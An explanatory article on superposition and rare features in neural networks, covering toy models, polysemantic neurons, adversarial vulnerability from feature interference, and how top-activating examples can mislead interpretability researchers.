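# Superposition and rare features: how a network's seldom-used behaviour escapes study

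## Features, neurons, attention heads and what it means to explain one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to work out how it computes its outputs. Researchers usually take one component at a time, find out which inputs activate it and what it then changes, and write a short description of its function. But many components have more than one function, and some of those functions may be used so rarely that an ordinary study would miss them. The leading explanation for why components have several functions is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. It can do this as long as most of those properties are absent most of the time.

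Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models, so a little of their anatomy comes first.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. The splits can be odd. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which may be one token after a space but two ("R" and "alph") without one. For each token the model looks up a vector, called its embedding, and at the end of the computation it turns the vector at that position into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which change with the text, while its weights stay the same.

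The vector at each position is a running total of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added to it. Elhage and colleagues call this total the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but far more neurons write to it. A layer of neurons typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1.

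A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, adds a constant and applies a nonlinearity. The simplest nonlinearity is the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. With a ReLU, the neuron's activation is a = ReLU(w·x + b), where x is the stream, w the neuron's input weights and b the constant. The neuron then adds a·u to the stream, where u is a fixed output vector. Whatever activates the neuron, it pushes the stream in the same direction, and only the size of the push varies. If it has two unrelated triggers, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart.

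An attention head moves information from one position to another, and its weights fall into two parts that one can study separately. One part, the QK circuit (for "query" and "key"), sets where the head looks: it scores each pair of positions and turns the scores into weights A_ij, the share of its attention that position i gives to position j. The other part, the OV circuit ("output" and "value"), sets what the head copies from there. The head's output at position i is

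h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

where x_j is the stream at position j, and the matrices W_V and W_O read from the stream and write back to it. A head often works in 64 or 128 dimensions, so unlike a neuron it can write quite different things on different occasions. The heads of a layer run in parallel and their outputs simply add up, which is why it makes sense to study one head at a time.

Attention heads often copy tokens. In a one-layer model with no neurons, Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads to be significantly copying, meaning that when such a head attends to a token, it tends to make that token more probable as the next one. They based the count on a summary statistic of the weights (the eigenvalues of the OV circuit), and they warned that a matrix can score perfectly on it and still make some attended tokens *less* likely. A description of a head can therefore be right on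 average and wrong for particular tokens, which is a small version of the central problem in this subject.

### A head that copies names

Suppose a researcher studies one attention head of a language model on ordinary web text. When the text has mentioned Marguerite and a later sentence needs a name, the head attends back to "Marguerite" and makes it more probable. The head does this on nearly every input where it is active. But on one token in 100,000, when the text is a table of tide times, it instead attends to the column headings and makes a line break more likely.

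One of the researcher's two standard measurements is next-token loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. It is measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6.

A researcher can also use ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its mean, or to its value on another input. If the model then does worse at a task, that is evidence that the component helped with that task.

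A researcher is studying an attention head. All the examples she sees that activate it contain names, and ablating it makes the model worse at handling names, so she writes "this head copies names". What has she claimed about the head?

A researcher who says "This head copies names" could mean any of three things. She may mean only that the head mostly copies names on web text sampled in its usual proportions. That is true, even though the head does something else on tide tables. She may mean that the head does nothing else on any web text, which is false, though she could search for a long time without finding a counterexample. Or she may mean that the head does nothing else on any input, including text unlike anything she sampled. It is easy to gather evidence for the first claim and then rely on one of the stronger ones.

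The figure of one in 100,000 also depends on the input being web text. In a harbour office's archive, the same head with the same weights might show the tide-table behaviour on one token in fifty, and "this head copies names" would describe the head poorly there. A claim about a component therefore needs to specify an input distribution, meaning the inputs over which the claim is supposed to hold and their frequencies. People who later use or attack the model may draw inputs from a different distribution than the one the researcher had in mind.

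For many purposes the modest claim is enough. Someone who wants to know how the model gets names right can ignore tide tables. But a safety claim that a model will *never* do something must hold even for the one token in 100,000. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) want to be able to make such claims about behaviours including deliberate deception, and they argue that this requires accounts that hold both across the full input distribution and outside it.

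Even careful studies can leave rare behaviour unexplained. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied curve-responsive neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Their work included collecting photographs that activate the neurons, drawing synthetic curves, and rotating images to see when the response faded. They also worked out the detection procedure from the weights and rebuilt it by setting weights by hand. They conceded that none of this fully ruled out "some rare secondary case" in which the neurons fire for something else. They found no sign of another cause of firing in the weights, but they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

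### Features as directions

The usual explanation for why a head has a second function starts from features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a floppy ear in a photograph or the fact that a text is in French. Most researchers take a feature to be a direction in the network's activations. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector contains x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their directions. A neuron that cleanly detects one thing is the special case in which a feature's direction lies along that neuron's axis.

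This is a working hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues put forward in 2020 as one of three openly speculative claims. In the toy-models paper, Elhage and colleagues say that it "isn't a trivial claim". They also could not settle on a definition of a feature. They considered three and wrote with one in mind, which defines features roughly as the things that would get their own neurons in a sufficiently large model. They argue that directions are the natural format for storing information because networks consist mostly of linear operations, so a later layer can pick up the information with a weighted sum. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) stayed agnostic on whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though finding similar features in different models inclined them towards the first view.

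Treating features as directions may also leave out some of a network's structure. *Relational Composition* (2024) points to "ID" vectors, which a network may use to track what belongs to what. Such a vector encodes a reference and has no meaning of its own in terms of the input, so a researcher who looks only for directions with a nameable meaning could miss it. Most work on rare behaviour still assumes that features are directions, and its results depend to some degree on that being roughly right.

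### Polysemantic, in superposition, or merely rare

Three ideas get mixed up at this point, and the tide-table head shows why it pays to keep them apart.

A component is *polysemantic* if it responds to, or does, several unrelated things. Polysemanticity is an observed property, and the standard example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked that it was not detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share; it detects whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are common. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* even claims that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in real image or text models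 has found them.

*Superposition* is an explanation for polysemantic neurons. It means that the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Reading off one feature then picks up a little of the features that overlap with it, an error that researchers call interference. Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons, as in a table of word embeddings, which can hold more features than it has dimensions.

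If a layer of neurons is in superposition, some of its neurons must be polysemantic, because there are more features than neurons. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, as Neel Nanda notes in a glossary quoted in the same post. Two features might be at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, so that each neuron helps represent both. The post lists this as one of three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

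Bricken and colleagues describe a model with four features, A, B, C and D, and a single neuron that either fires or does not. Exactly one feature is present at a time, each equally often, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with zero loss. In the other three quarters of cases, it assigns equal probability to the three remaining tokens, for a loss of ln 3 nats. The average loss is therefore ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two equally likely tokens to choose between, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, and therefore the polysemantic neuron, even though one neuron cannot hold overlapping directions. This matches what happened when Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. The constraint eliminated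 superposition, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

A *rare* feature is one with a low frequency p, the fraction of inputs or tokens on which it is active. The term doesn't describe how the feature is stored, and a rare feature may have a neuron to itself. The meanings of a polysemantic neuron don't have to be rare either, since A and B above each turn up a quarter of the time. Real features can be very rare. Elhage and colleagues remark in the 2022 paper that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

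The tide-table behaviour is rare, and it makes the head polysemantic. We would have to look at the model's other features to tell whether superposition is the cause. Rarity and superposition are still connected, because two features can overlap with little interference if they are almost never present together.

### From word senses to toy models

The earliest version of the idea that Elhage and colleagues know of concerned words. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what the single vector for a word like "tie" contains, given that a tie may be a garment, a drawn match or something one does with string. Their answer was a weighted sum:

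v_tie ≈ α₁v_tie1 + α₂v_tie2 + α₃v_tie3 + …

where each term on the right is the vector that the sense would have had if it were a word of its own. Under their model of how text arises, they proved for a word with two senses that each weight is that sense's share of the word's occurrences. They tested this by fusing random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words and retraining the vectors. With ten such pairs, the trained vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the predicted ones (1 would be a perfect match). With 30,000 pairs, which used up about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7.

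Arora and colleagues also used sparse coding to break word vectors back into senses. They rewrote each 300-dimensional vector as a combination of at most five directions from a shared set of about 2,000, and the five usually matched distinct senses. But rare senses were already hard to recover. A sense that accounts for one use in a thousand gets a weight of about 0.001, and they observed that when they allowed more directions per word, the extra ones had coefficients too small to distinguish from noise.

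Rare features in a running network pose a different difficulty from rare senses in a word vector. A word's vector is fixed and combines all of its senses, so a rare sense is always weak. A network computes new activations for each input, so a rare feature can be absent on nearly all inputs and then appear at full strength.

Vision researchers came to superposition by studying neurons that were hard to interpret. In one layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector, which looks for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because the network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them again, the researchers concluded that the mixing was in some sense deliberate, a way to save neurons for more important tasks. It does little harm as long as cars and dogs do not appear in the same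 picture.

That reading of one InceptionV1 circuit was persuasive, but nobody could check it against a list of the network's features, because no such list exists. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks small enough to inspect completely, using synthetic data whose features they had defined.

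## Why features that seldom meet share the same direction, and what happens when they do meet

Elhage and colleagues' 2022 toy models compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. Each reconstructed value is a weighted sum of the stored numbers plus a constant, passed through a ReLU, and training reduces the squared error. The features are zero on many inputs, and the more often a feature is zero, the sparser it is.

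The smallest of these models has two features, A and B, but only one dimension to store them in. If the network stores them in opposite directions, as the single number a − b, the ReLUs on the outputs can separate them unless an input contains both.

A component with a rare behaviour usually involves a common feature A and a rare feature B, and a short calculation shows when it pays to store both in one direction.

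### A common feature and a rare one

Suppose feature A is active on a fraction p_A of inputs, feature B on a fraction p_B, and both on a fraction q. An active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1, whose square averages 1/3, so ignoring B adds p_B/3 to the average squared error.

Storing B opposite A causes no error when only one of them is active. When both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, and there are two errors, so sharing a direction adds an average squared error of q/3, where q is the probability that both are active.

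Sharing therefore replaces a loss of p_B/3 with one of q/3. The network gives up a fraction q/p_B of B's benefit. This fraction is P(A given B), the probability that A is active when B is. It doesn't depend on B's own frequency, because the loss from sharing and the benefit both arise only on inputs that contain B.

The features may also differ in importance, the weight that the loss gives to each one's errors. With importances I_A and I_B, ignoring B costs p_B·I_B/3 and sharing costs q(I_A + I_B)/6. Sharing gives the lower loss when

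P(A given B) < 2·I_B / (I_A + I_B)

If the two are equally important, the right-hand side is 1, and sharing pays unless A accompanies B every time. If A is nine times as important, the limit falls to 0.2. (Keeping B and dropping A is never better than sharing as long as A is at least as important as B.)

Suppose feature A is active on 300,000 of a million inputs and has an importance of 9, while feature B is active on 1,000 and has an importance of 1.

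| What the network does with B | Inputs containing both | Total loss over a million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores B | does not matter | 333 |
| Stores B opposite A, and the two are independent | 300 | 500 |
| Stores B opposite A, and A is present in 2% of B's inputs | 20 | 33 |
| Stores B opposite A, and the two never meet | 0 | 0 |

If A and B are independent, the network does better by not representing B. If A appears in only 2% of B's inputs, sharing a direction keeps 90% of the benefit. Most of the lost 10% comes from errors in A, which count nine times as much as errors in B. If A were as rare as B and independent of it, the two would meet about once in the million inputs, and the loss from sharing would be less than 2. So two rare features can share a direction even when they are independent, but a rare, minor feature can share with a common, important one only if the two seldom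 meet. Copying names in prose and finding line breaks in tide tables could well be such a pair, since tide tables seldom require copying a name.

The calculation compares only three arrangements and fixes the constants in the outputs at zero, whereas a trained network can adjust those constants or store B at partial strength. It also does not show whether training will find the better arrangement. In the 2% case, storing B lowers the total loss over a million inputs by only 300 units, which is a very weak training signal.

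### What training does with features that come in groups

Elhage and colleagues also trained models on data in which they controlled which features appeared together. A correlated set imitates a bundle such as fur, ears and eyes in pictures of animals. One random draw turns the whole set on or off, and when it is on, each feature takes its own random value. An anti-correlated set is also off most of the time, but when it is on, exactly one randomly chosen feature is active, so any two features in the set have q = 0.

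The first of these models had two hidden dimensions, so the researchers could plot each feature's direction as a point in the plane. Anti-correlated features tended to interfere, mostly by lying in opposite directions, as expected from the calculation. Correlated features tended to lie at right angles, where they do not interfere. When there was no room for that, training put them close together, so that one feature slightly strengthened the other instead of cancelling it. When there was even less room, the model merged two correlated features a and b into one direction, (a + b)/√2, and no longer represented the difference between them.

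In a model with six features in three correlated pairs, very sparse features formed a hexagon with partners side by side. As the researchers made the features denser, partners moved together and merged, until the result matched principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Another model had three dimensions to hold two correlated sets of three features. Training often ended in an octahedron, with features from the same set at right angles and each feature opposite one from the other set.

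Elhage and colleagues found that correlations strongly influence which features a network groups together. Two models trained on similar data may well make the same odd combination, such as a neuron that mixes cats with cars, so finding a neuron in both is poor evidence that it has a single meaning. The comparison would be a better test for polysemantic neurons if networks grouped features at random, because a mixed neuron in one model would then probably have no counterpart in the other.

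They then trained a larger model on two sets of correlated features. The model as a whole was in superposition, but the features within each set were almost at right angles, an arrangement the researchers called a local almost-orthogonal basis. They suggested that if this holds in real networks, methods like PCA, which superposition would otherwise make unreliable, might work on inputs that activate only one such set.

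Studying a narrow set of inputs can hide superposition. Suppose someone studies a component only on news reports. The features that news reports activate have occurred together throughout training, so they may be nearly orthogonal, and everything the component does may separate cleanly. Any overlap would be with features from tide tables or computer code, which the sample doesn't contain. Finding no superposition in a narrow sample is therefore weak evidence about the component in general, because one would expect roughly the same result even if the component were heavily shared.

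### When interference helps

So far, overlap has been a drawback of storing more features. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that this account is incomplete for real text, where words co-occur in partly predictable patterns. They used words as their features because they needed known features with realistic correlations. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. This gave 1.6 million training examples. They then trained an autoencoder with the 2022 design to compress each list of words into between a few hundred and 1,000 dimensions and reconstruct it.

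In these models, words that occur together can improve each other's reconstruction. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, so when both words are present, "December" adds to the reconstruction of "Christmas". If a passage mentions all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel, and the model does not wrongly reconstruct it. The directions for the months lie in order around a circle, because January appears with February and December more often than with August. No two months are at right angles, yet a decoder with no ReLU recovered them with an R² of 0.98, where 1 means perfect recovery.

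Prieto and colleagues trace part of the effect to weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. To store d features separately and filter out the interference, a network needs a total squared weight of about d. If it instead projects them onto m shared dimensions, where m can be much smaller than d, it needs only m. The projection loses little when correlations in the data let a few dimensions account for most of the variation. In the text models, related words clustered less at 800 dimensions than at 200, but adding weight decay brought the clusters back.

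These results don't refute the 2022 account. In a smaller experiment with twelve synthetic features, with cyclical correlations like those of the months, the model arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it switched to opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave every feature its own dimension. Both arrangements can also occur in one model. In an 800-dimensional text model, Prieto and colleagues classed the 522 most frequent words as readable without a ReLU, using an R² of 0.5 as the threshold, while another 4,073 less frequent words needed one to filter out interference.

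"Beatles" and the band members' surnames appear too rarely in the data to get nearly independent dimensions. When the researchers gave the model one of these words alone, it recovered almost nothing. In real passages, R² for these words was above 0.5, because related words supplied much of the evidence. The model reconstructed "Beatles" better in 81% of the validation passages containing it than in isolation. Researchers usually remove everything else to test a feature cleanly, but here that test would suggest that the model hardly represents the word at all.

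The inequality above counts every meeting of two features as a loss, which is right for unrelated features in opposite directions but wrong for features that predict each other. A researcher would see nothing odd in a direction shared by "December" and "Christmas", because it looks like a single topic. An unrelated second function is more likely to come from features that share a direction because they seldom meet. This evidence comes from models of word lists, which are much simpler than a language model's activations, and Prieto and colleagues cannot yet fully explain when each mechanism dominates.

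### When features that exclude each other meet

Helpful interference depends on new inputs having the same correlations as the training data, and storing two features in opposite directions depends on the two not being active together. If features A and B were never active together in training and a new input activates both at full strength, the stored number is zero and the network represents neither. No training example penalised this, so training did not adjust the weights to prevent it.

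In a larger network, a feature may overlap slightly with many others. In the toy model without superposition, the weights from all the inputs to one feature's output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …), and with superposition they become something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …). On ordinary inputs, few of the other features are active, and a negative constant added before the ReLU removes the small interference they cause. An attacker can instead change all of them slightly, each in the direction that does the most harm.

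Suppose a feature overlaps with 300 others by 0.1 each, and an attacker may change the input by a total length of λ. Changing only that feature shifts its output by λ, before the constant is added and the ReLU is applied. Spreading the same change over all 301 features in proportion to their weights doubles the shift, to λ√(1 + 300 × 0.01) = 2λ, even though each of the other 300 features changes by only 0.05λ.

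Adversarial examples are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network go wrong. Elhage and colleagues measured how badly such changes damaged their toy models, limiting each change to a tenth of the average input's length. They derived the attacks directly from the weights, because gradient descent had trouble finding them when the ReLUs were off 99% of the time. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. More data would not necessarily help, since superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited sparse data. The researchers hesitated to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, because other good theories do not involve it.

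In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, using a gradient attack with a little added noise. They again found that vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs, which they could not explain. They then reversed the experiment and found that adversarial training, which uses a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, reduced the number of features per dimension. They suggest thinking of ordinary training as minimising average interference and of adversarial training as minimising the worst case. Interference between two features that meet once in a million inputs barely affects the average, but it may well be the worst case.

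Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct, because nobody can count its features. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. With the number of active directions held fixed, the autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately when the classifier had been adversarially trained, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. A strong multi-step attack also raised the average number of active directions in the last layer from 126 to 351, whereas a single-step attack raised it only to 128. The increase to 351 would be expected if attacks work by activating unusual combinations of features, but a dictionary might also need more directions to describe any activations unlike those it was trained on.

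Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a toy classifier in which certain inputs count as evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. This let them recompute the correct answer after an attack, and they counted the attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. With fewer dimensions, some attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those predicted from the interference between classes, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the network is linear and the predicted direction is just the gradient that the attack follows anyway. In a better test, the researchers kept one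 class at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the inputs that count as evidence for that class.

They also varied which inputs tended to be active together and tested attacks made for one model on another model trained from a different random start. When the inputs were independent, 5% of attacks transferred. This rose to 33% when inputs came in pairs, and to 98% when the co-occurrences formed one cycle through all the classes, a pattern that led every model to nearly the same arrangement. The same effect could give separately trained models the same polysemantic neurons.

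Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer to image classifiers, before the output. One attack that changed a classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between class directions. With ten classes and two dimensions, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89, and with ten dimensions it fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and that such attacks will generally activate features in combinations that natural data never produces.

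### Does making a network robust reduce superposition?

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, one might expect adversarial training to reduce it. It did in the 2022 toy models, but Elhage and colleagues needed attacks of 80% of the input's length to eliminate it completely. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarially trained networks have less superposition because they stop representing features that small perturbations can disrupt.

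Elimadi gave toy models 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. At each of four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained model dropped all 70 weak features and kept all 30 strong ones. The normally trained model dropped no features at the two sparsest levels. The strong features that survived appeared to form nearly opposite pairs.

The clean result depends a good deal on the set-up. An attack could change the input by a tenth of its average length, which with these settings is roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature can take. An attacker could overwrite any weak feature entirely, so keeping one was of little use to the network. The interference figures also need checking, because the printed formula compares the model's 20 hidden dimensions with one another rather than its 100 features. Every feature in the experiment had the same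 frequency, and the network dropped features because they were weak, so the result is not evidence that adversarial training would remove a feature that is rare but strong.

There is also evidence against the general claim. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained several kinds of image classifier and found that superposition sometimes increased as the network became more robust. It tended to increase on simple tasks in networks with spare capacity, and to decrease on harder tasks or in smaller networks. Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 result could fit the second pattern, since they used ImageNet, a demanding task with 1,000 classes.

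However, the studies measure different things. Bereska and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, take each direction's share of the total activation, and compute an effective number of features from the entropy of those shares. In toy models this number agreed well with the true one (a correlation of 0.94), but it gives rare features almost no weight. If a layer has an effective count of 1,000, adding a feature with a hundred-thousandth of the activation raises the count by about 0.06. A network could therefore gain or lose quite a few rare features without changing the count much.

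### Behaviour learned for rare inputs, and errors on unnatural ones

A component can therefore do something unexpected for two different reasons. The head that attends to column headings in tide tables has learned a seldom-used skill, because attending to them lowered the loss on tide tables in training. When A and B cancel on an input unlike anything in training, the output is a by-product of the directions training gave to two features that the network never had to handle together. A study of ordinary text can miss both behaviours, and an attacker could exploit either. A guarantee about every possible input has to cover both, but an account of what the network has learned can leave out the cancellation.

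Removing a behaviour on the natural inputs where it occurs, and measuring the change in loss, helps show whether it is useful or a result of interference. If the loss rises, the behaviour was probably useful; if it falls, interference is the likelier explanation. The case may also be mixed, as with "Beatles", where overlap with other words was part of how the model recovered the word. Finding a natural input on which the behaviour occurs is less informative, because interference can occur on natural inputs too. In the worked example, A and B met on 20 natural inputs in a million, and the network got all 20 wrong. Those errors remained after training because sharing a direction reduced the loss on the other 980 inputs containing B by much more than the errors increased it.

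This test requires a natural example. If someone finds an odd response by optimising an input or editing activations directly, they do not yet know whether the network learned it. Editing activations can activate pathways that no ordinary input uses. But if they cannot find a natural example, that may only mean the sample was too small.

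## How one neuron comes to carry a second, unrelated meaning

The toy models so far only store features and read them back. Neurons in a language model also compute with features, so a shared neuron has to perform two computations with one set of input weights and, unlike an attention head, a single output vector u.

Suppose a neuron has an input weight of 1 for Korean text and 1 for academic citations. If only one is present, at strength 0.8, the neuron adds 0.8u to the residual stream, where u is its output vector, and later layers cannot distinguish the two cases from 0.8u alone. If u raises the scores of both Korean characters and years in brackets, the neuron raises both every time it fires.

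Other neurons have to supply the missing information. In this invented example, four neurons serve six features, and each feature activates a different pair.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Citations | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Web requests | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recipes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chess moves | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Song lyrics | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

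To read a feature, a later layer adds the activations of the feature's two neurons, subtracts those of the other two, halves the result and applies a ReLU. The layer can do this only if the neurons' output vectors are different enough for it to separate them. Korean text at strength 0.8 gives activations of 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0, so the reading for Korean is 0.8 and all the others are zero. In a Korean recipe, the layer reads both the Korean and recipe features correctly because they share neuron 2. But the lyrics of a Korean song activate all four neurons equally, which makes every reading zero, so the arrangement works well only if Korean text and song lyrics rarely occur together.

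### Computing with too few neurons

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds arrangements like this when the network has to compute something. They trained a network to output the absolute value of each of 100 features. Each feature was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between −1 and 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact answer takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. With three features and six neurons, training found exactly this solution. The network with 100 features had only 40 neurons, enough to handle 20 of them exactly.

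When the features were dense, each neuron served one feature and the network ignored the rest. When they were sparse enough, the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than its neurons could handle separately. At intermediate sparsity, some neurons served one feature and others served several. The neurons for the most important features tended to serve only one. Many of the others had a large weight for one *primary* feature and smaller weights for one or more *secondary* features.

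The researchers twice found a pattern they call asymmetric superposition in the weights of one such network. For example, a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, so its activation is ReLU(2A − ½B). Its output weights have the reciprocal magnitudes, ½ for A's output and 2 for B's. If A is 1 and B is absent, the activation is 2 and A's output is 1. If B is −1 and A is absent, the activation is only ½, but the larger output weight brings B's output to 1.

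The errors are very unequal. B at −1 adds only ¼ to A's output, whereas with weights of 1 and −1 it would have added 1. But A at 1 adds 4 to B's output, so the network would output a large B when B is absent. A second neuron can prevent this by firing when A is positive and subtracting 5 from B's output for each unit of A. B's total is then −1, which the final ReLU turns into zero. Errors remain on inputs that contain both features. With A at 1 and B at −1, B's output should be 1, but the second neuron reduces it to zero.

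### What the strongest examples leave out

To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model and read the passages that activate the neuron most. For the neuron above, A alone can produce an activation of up to 2, and B alone up to ½. Suppose that in a million inputs, A is active on 1,000 and B on 10,000, ignoring the few that contain both. A is positive in about 500 of its inputs, and in about 375 of those it pushes the activation above ½. B activates the neuron about 5,000 times, but never above ½. B therefore accounts for about ten in eleven of the inputs that activate the neuron, but the 375 or so that activate it most all contain A.

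More text would not help, because it would only add more examples of A to the top of the list. An input with both features could reach 2.5 and rank first, but a reader who had just seen 20 examples of A would probably take it for another one.

B is hidden in this example because it is weak, but a feature can also be hidden because it is rare. If two features activate a neuron equally strongly but one accounts for only 1 in 1,000 of the activating inputs, that feature has about a 2% chance of appearing among the top 20 examples. A secondary feature that is both weak and rare is even harder to find.

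Elhage and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real language models, where many neurons look interpretable at their strongest activations but turn out to have other meanings at weaker ones. Bricken and colleagues had relied too much on top examples in earlier work, so in 2023 they sampled evenly across the range of activations. One of the researchers scored 162 neurons and dictionary features for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median dictionary feature scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

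### A feature that no neuron revealed

One of those dictionary features responds to Hebrew script. Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features, without labels, on the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer language model. They chose to study the Hebrew feature closely, along with features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and the base64 text encoding, because a computer can easily recognise such text. They acknowledged that this made the examples cherry-picked.

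Hebrew letters have their own block in Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters. The researchers used this to score text by how much more probable it would be in Hebrew than in the dataset as a whole. The direction's strong activations were mostly on Hebrew. Many of the exceptions were spaces and punctuation marks, which belong to other blocks even when they occur in Hebrew text. Its weak activations also occurred on other languages, especially those with scripts of their own.

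The direction's activity had a correlation of 0.55 with the Hebrew score, which is lower than one might expect for a Hebrew detector. This may be partly because the model often splits a Hebrew letter into two tokens, and a separate direction responds to the first token. The direction also makes Hebrew characters and parts of characters more probable in the output. In a second model, trained on the same data from a different random start, the researchers found a direction whose activity had a correlation of 0.92 with that of the original direction.

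They then looked for a Hebrew neuron, but the one that best matched the direction had a correlation with it of only 0.1. They also found no neuron with letters from the main Hebrew block among its top examples. Someone who had read the top examples of all 512 neurons would have had no reason to think the model represented Hebrew.

The Arabic direction, which Bricken and colleagues analysed in more detail, suggests why. Its best-matching neuron is the same as Hebrew's and responds to a mixture of non-English languages. They point out that languages are natural candidates for sharing because they rarely occur together. The Arabic direction also draws on many neurons, 27 of which have coefficients of at least 0.1. The three largest coefficients are negative, which means that Arabic text goes with *lower* activation in those neurons, so a list of top-activating examples cannot show their contribution.

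### When the apparent meaning changes with the dataset

Top examples can also mislead by showing a clear pattern that isn't the neuron's meaning. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018. They represented each sentence by the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer computes at a marker placed before the first word, and called each coordinate a neuron. These neurons are coordinates of a layer's output, unlike the neurons with ReLUs discussed above.

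Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events, and among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found a consistent pattern and probably stopped there.

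To see how general this was, the researchers collected 624,712 sentences from four sources. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it held a neuron's top examples, the top examples for a random direction, or a random selection.

| What the ten sentences were | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
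| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

Across the four sources, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Random directions produced patterns just as often, so this figure should not be read as 2.5 learned functions per neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain most of the effect by the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours, and so to have something in common. In another dataset, the furthest sentences are in a different place and have something else in common.

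Some of the patterns also came from the annotators. One reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another reported only 23 in 40 sets. Unusual sentences had a large influence too, with the most isolated 1% of the Quora sentences supplying 48% of all top examples. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed that 1%, and even when they removed the most isolated 10%.

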